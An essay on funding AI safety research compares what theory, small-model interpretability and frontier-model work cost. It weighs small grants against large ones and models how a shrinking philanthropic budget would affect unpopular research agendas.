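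The field is also spending in expectation of money that hasn't arrived. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that every year, about $40 billion a year would go to all causes. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow now so that they can use such money well later. That is sensible if the money comes, but if it doesn't, groups that doubled their payroll will face a shortfall even if nobody cuts their funding below its 2025 level.

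A slump would probably make computing and skilled staff cheaper, so half the budget would buy more than half the research. The effect could also be softer because donors are not all exposed in the same way. Astralis, for example, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees, though its donors could still own technology shares through ordinary investments.

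### What different agendas cost

Theoretical work is the cheapest to keep going. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have goals, and whether such a system could be made to accept correction. They need salaries, colleagues and time. In SFF's 2026 round, the technical research of the Agent Foundations Field Network received $203,000, James Payor's work on the foundations of formal verification received $207,000, and the Eisenstat Research Program received $500,000.

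Interpretability on small open models costs more. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it, and a small one runs on a few graphics chips. SFF recommended $647,000 for Simplex and up to $829,000 for Timaeus, two groups that study the structures networks form as they learn. These grants are only part of the groups' budgets, but they suggest the order of magnitude of the cost.

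Some questions arise only with the most capable models. A small model can't show whether a far more capable one would hide its intentions from its supervisors, or whether a method for containing it would work. Redwood Research, which develops such methods, is to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. The money pays for a large team as well as computing. A smaller group could study the same questions by renting access to a company's models, but it would depend on companies to sell that access, and some experiments require a model's weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

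The cost of research depends on more than its subject. Coefficient Giving has approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Theoretical research can survive without a large grant, but it can use one if there are people to do the work.

### Which agendas are out of favour

Funding is one indication of which agendas have few supporters. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong of Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) recorded technical safety grants in 2024. It found that 68 per cent of the $28 million total went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. That left about $9 million for theory, interpretability and everything else. This is weak evidence because it covers one year and one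 funder. The $28 million is also only a sixth of what Coefficient Giving now reports for that year, though the larger figure includes security and recruitment.

The topics that funders ask for are another rough guide. The 2026 calls from Schmidt Sciences, the American government programme AI Forge and a $5 million fund set up by the company Mercor all include interpretability. The last two also include work on controlling AI systems. None of the three mentions the theory of agents. A separate fund for corrigibility, the study of systems that accept correction, had more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave eight of them a total of $132,000.

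By these counts, the mathematical theory of agents is the best candidate for a minority agenda today. Interpretability as a whole is not one, though particular approaches to it may be. But neither count measures expert opinion. A field can spend little on theory because theorists cost little to fund, or because few good theorists apply. Only a survey of researchers could show that most consider the work unpromising.

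If the count is right, the agenda most in need of protection is also the cheapest. Neural network research had the same advantage in 2003, when a professor needed only a few students and ordinary computers. Small grants will look much better in such cases than they would for an unpopular agenda that needed thousands of chips.

### A grant that has to cover a salary

Canadian universities paid the professors who held Discovery Grants, so the grants did not have to cover their salaries. Many safety researchers work for charities or on their own, without tenure, so a grant must cover their living costs first. If running costs and payroll taxes take 20 per cent of a $100,000 grant, the researcher earns $80,000 and has nothing left for an assistant or computing. Schmidt Sciences is offering research fellows $160,000 for 2027. An average Discovery Grant, worth about C$47,000 a year, would not support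 a safety researcher in an expensive place.

Researchers who lose a grant therefore also lose their job. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, warns that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer post instead. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the project pays monthly in arrears once researchers have reported on their milestones, with an advance only in exceptional cases. It accepts only people based at an institution. A university can easily wait a month for its money, but a new two-person charity may not be able to.

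A funder with spare money now could buy some of the protection that tenure gave Hinton and Bengio by endowing university posts. At a 4 per cent payout, $3.75 million would pay a $150,000 salary indefinitely, so $20 million could endow five posts that would outlast the funder. But the university would choose the later holders, and might well replace a retiring theorist with somebody in a more popular area. To prevent that, the funder would have to write the subject into the terms of the gift, and accept that the post might one day be tied to a research agenda that should have ended.

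### What AI research agents would change

AI systems that write code and run experiments could let some research agendas survive with fewer people and less money. Suppose an interpretability group employs four people at $125,000 each and spends $100,000 on computing, for a total of $600,000. If two people could do the same work by spending $150,000 on computing and AI agents, the group would need $400,000. A theorist working alone might gain even more from an agent that can check proofs.

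Agents would help less where salaries are a small part of the budget. If a group spends $4 million a year on work with frontier models, and only $1 million of that is for staff, halving the staff saves an eighth of the budget. The group could easily spend that saving on chips, because every experiment needs them and agents can think up experiments faster than people can.

Competing research groups will have AI agents too. If most groups can run ten times as many experiments, a reviewer may judge a group with a small computing budget unproductive even though it is doing more than it used to. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to consider larger computing budgets. So agents probably lower the cost of theory and work on small models, but raise the amount of money a group needs to look competitive in popular areas.

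Agents could also leave an agenda without successors. If a professor saves money by replacing two junior researchers with agents, the research may go faster for ten years and then stop when the professor retires, because no one has been trained to continue it.

### The arguments for each approach

EA Funds makes a good case for small grants. It argues that the field lacks organisations more than money, and that a first $25,000 often determines whether someone tries out an idea. More importantly for minority agendas, it also argues that many funders start with a view of what should exist and look for someone to build it, so they miss ideas that haven't occurred to them. A fund that accepts applications from anyone will hear about some of those ideas.

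Small grants needn't involve much paperwork. BlueDot has made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000 each. The application takes about 15 minutes, and the decision takes five days on average. BlueDot has also made 95 larger grants, averaging about $59,000, to people who are moving into the field.

But nearly all of these programmes help people to start, and base funding has to help them continue. A theorist in the tenth year of unfashionable work is no longer an early-stage project, and may have no realistic prospect of either a $5 million grant or $100,000 a year.

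The end of the Long-Term Future Fund also suggests that small grants are a burden to give. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's outgoing head writes that grants to individuals and other unusual recipients took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. He thinks the field is limited most by its ability to notice important ideas that others underrate, rather than by the hours available to review applications. His fund relied on grantmakers who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. If he is right, out-of-favour research needs people who are better at choosing what to fund more than it needs additional grants.

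The best-known argument for bold bets is Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares philanthropy to venture capital, where most investments fail and a few enormous successes pay for the rest. This approach favours minority agendas. A funder who follows it shouldn't demand strong evidence in advance or defer to expert opinion, because the best opportunities are often ones that conventional opinion has neglected. Karnofsky also prefers to have few people involved in each decision.

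It doesn't favour large grants, though, and EA Funds cites the same idea in support of small ones. Suppose that each $100,000 grant has an independent 1 per cent chance of a great success. Two hundred of them, costing $20 million, give an 87 per cent chance of at least one great success. Four grants of $5 million would each need a 40 per cent chance to do as well. A large group might have such a chance if the work is impossible on a small budget, but the funder has to show that, rather than just say that successes are rare and valuable.

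Hits-based giving also makes bad judgement hard to detect, because a funder who expects most grants to fail can explain away any number of failures. The funder could state beforehand how many successes a portfolio should produce in, say, ten years. But even that may be too soon to judge a minority agenda. CIFAR took Hinton on in 1987, and neural networks were still out of favour in 1997.

Coefficient Giving has more specific reasons for giving large grants. Strong teams can use more computing power, they have to match company salaries, and they need time to hire, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. These reasons are persuasive for Redwood's kind of work but weaker for theory, where $5 million would pay for dozens of people and there may not be dozens of good candidates.

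Large grants are attractive partly because they take less staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it can do. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety. To give away $1 billion in grants of $100,000, they would have to make 10,000 grants, or about 133 each. In 2025 Coefficient published 232 grants in total. A foundation of that size will make large grants whether or not they are the best way to support research, unless it pays other organisations to make small ones, as Coefficient does with BlueDot.

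Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that philanthropy should support things that have a strong ethical case but lack both majority support among voters and a market. A private donor can do this, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded AI safety at a time when most people found the subject strange. Berger's principle doesn't help an agenda that the donor's own staff also find strange. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it, which makes unusual choices easier. But its grantmakers all follow one organisation's strategy, so they don't act as dozens of independent selectors.

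Many people in the field want a mixture of small and large grants. EA Funds points out that large grants to established organisations depend on earlier, smaller ones that got those organisations going. SFF deliberately combines the two. About 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and recipients can then be considered for more money in a formal round.

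This is a little like giving 40 reviewers a golden ticket each. An unpopular agenda that had a 29 per cent chance of a ticket from five reviewers would have a 94 per cent chance from 40, if each reviewer decided independently and at the same odds. The true figure is surely lower, because SFF chooses its Speculators and many of them probably know one another, but an unpopular agenda still has a better chance when many people can each say yes.

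SFF also tries to broaden its grantees' funding through matching pledges, as its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains. A donor promises to match what a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit, and applicants who accept these terms get a boost in their evaluation. This should make popular groups more independent, but it is a bad way to protect a minority agenda because its researchers have few other donors to approach. If a group has a one-to-one pledge of up to $200,000 but can raise only $50,000 elsewhere, it gets $50,000 in matching money, for a total of $100,000. In a downturn, its outside donations would shrink, and the matching money would shrink with them.

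### Dividing $20 million

A funder with $20 million a year could make 200 grants of $100,000, support four groups at $5 million each, or make 100 grants and support two groups. To compare these plans, suppose agent theory needs $200,000 a year to stay alive, enough for one experienced researcher and one trainee. Interpretability on small models needs the $600,000 worked out above, and work on frontier models needs $4 million.

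Suppose also that researchers choose their own topics and that, of every 100 small grants, 4 go to theory, 30 to interpretability on small models, 10 to work on frontier models and the rest to other subjects. When the funder picks four large groups, one works on interpretability, one on frontier models and two on something else. When it picks two, one works on frontier models. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the funders' apparent preferences.

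| Plan | Theory (needs $0.2M) | Interpretability (needs $0.6M) | Frontier models (need $4M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20M: 200 grants | $0.8M | $6M | $2M, too little |
| $20M: four groups | Nothing | $5M | $5M |
| $20M: 100 grants and two groups | $0.4M | $3M | $6M |
| $10M: 100 grants | $0.4M | $3M | $1M, too little |
| $10M: two groups | Nothing | $5M or nothing | $5M or nothing |
| $10M: 50 grants and one group | $0.2M | $1.5M | $5.5M, or $0.5M if its group closes |

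At $20 million, only the mixture keeps all three agendas alive. The 200 small grants include $2 million for work on frontier models, but that money is split among 20 people with $100,000 each, who can't easily pool it to run a single laboratory. Funding four large groups leaves theory with nothing, although 4% of one group's budget would be enough to keep it alive.

When the budget halves, the funder of small grants can cut their number or their size. If it keeps all 200 grants but cuts each to $50,000, researchers with university salaries can carry on, but most of the others, who lack tenure, will have to leave. Sharing a cut equally worked tolerably well in Canada, but in AI safety it is better to halve the number of grants, provided the theorists are not the first to lose theirs.

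That proviso matters. Suppose each of the eight theorists has an independent 50 per cent chance of keeping a grant. The chance that at least two remain, enough for the minimum of one researcher and one trainee, is 96 per cent. The mixture starts with only four theorists, so the chance falls to 69 per cent. But a panel that has to drop half its grants may well drop the least popular subject altogether. When the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its income in 2023, it put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants it wanted to make. A cut of that kind would have left nothing for any agenda whose researchers all ranked in the bottom 40 per cent.

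The funder of large groups has the opposite problem. If it gives all four groups $2.5 million each, interpretability does well but the group on frontier models falls below its threshold. If it instead gives $5 million each to two groups chosen at random, there is a one in six chance that it drops both interpretability and frontier models. Theory is still unfunded, whichever two are chosen.

The funder would do better to match the size of each grant to the agenda. Funding one group of the minimum size on each of the three agendas would cost $4.8 million. Funding two on each would cost $9.6 million, which just fits within the halved budget but would leave almost nothing for other agendas or newcomers. Of that $9.6 million, only $400,000 would go to the two theory groups, while $8 million would go to the two groups working on frontier models. The funder can therefore easily afford to guarantee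 support for cheap agendas, even in bad times, but will find it hard to decide whether to keep an expensive one.

The right answer also depends on what other funders do. Twenty million dollars is about 1 per cent of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026. While Coefficient Giving and the companies pay for large groups, a funder of that size adds more by offering long, renewable salaries to researchers they overlook. If Coefficient Giving halved its budget, the field would lose $500 million a year, 25 times this funder's entire $20 million. The smaller funder could then sustain five groups that work on frontier models, at their minimum of $4 million each, or pay 200 theorists $100,000 each.
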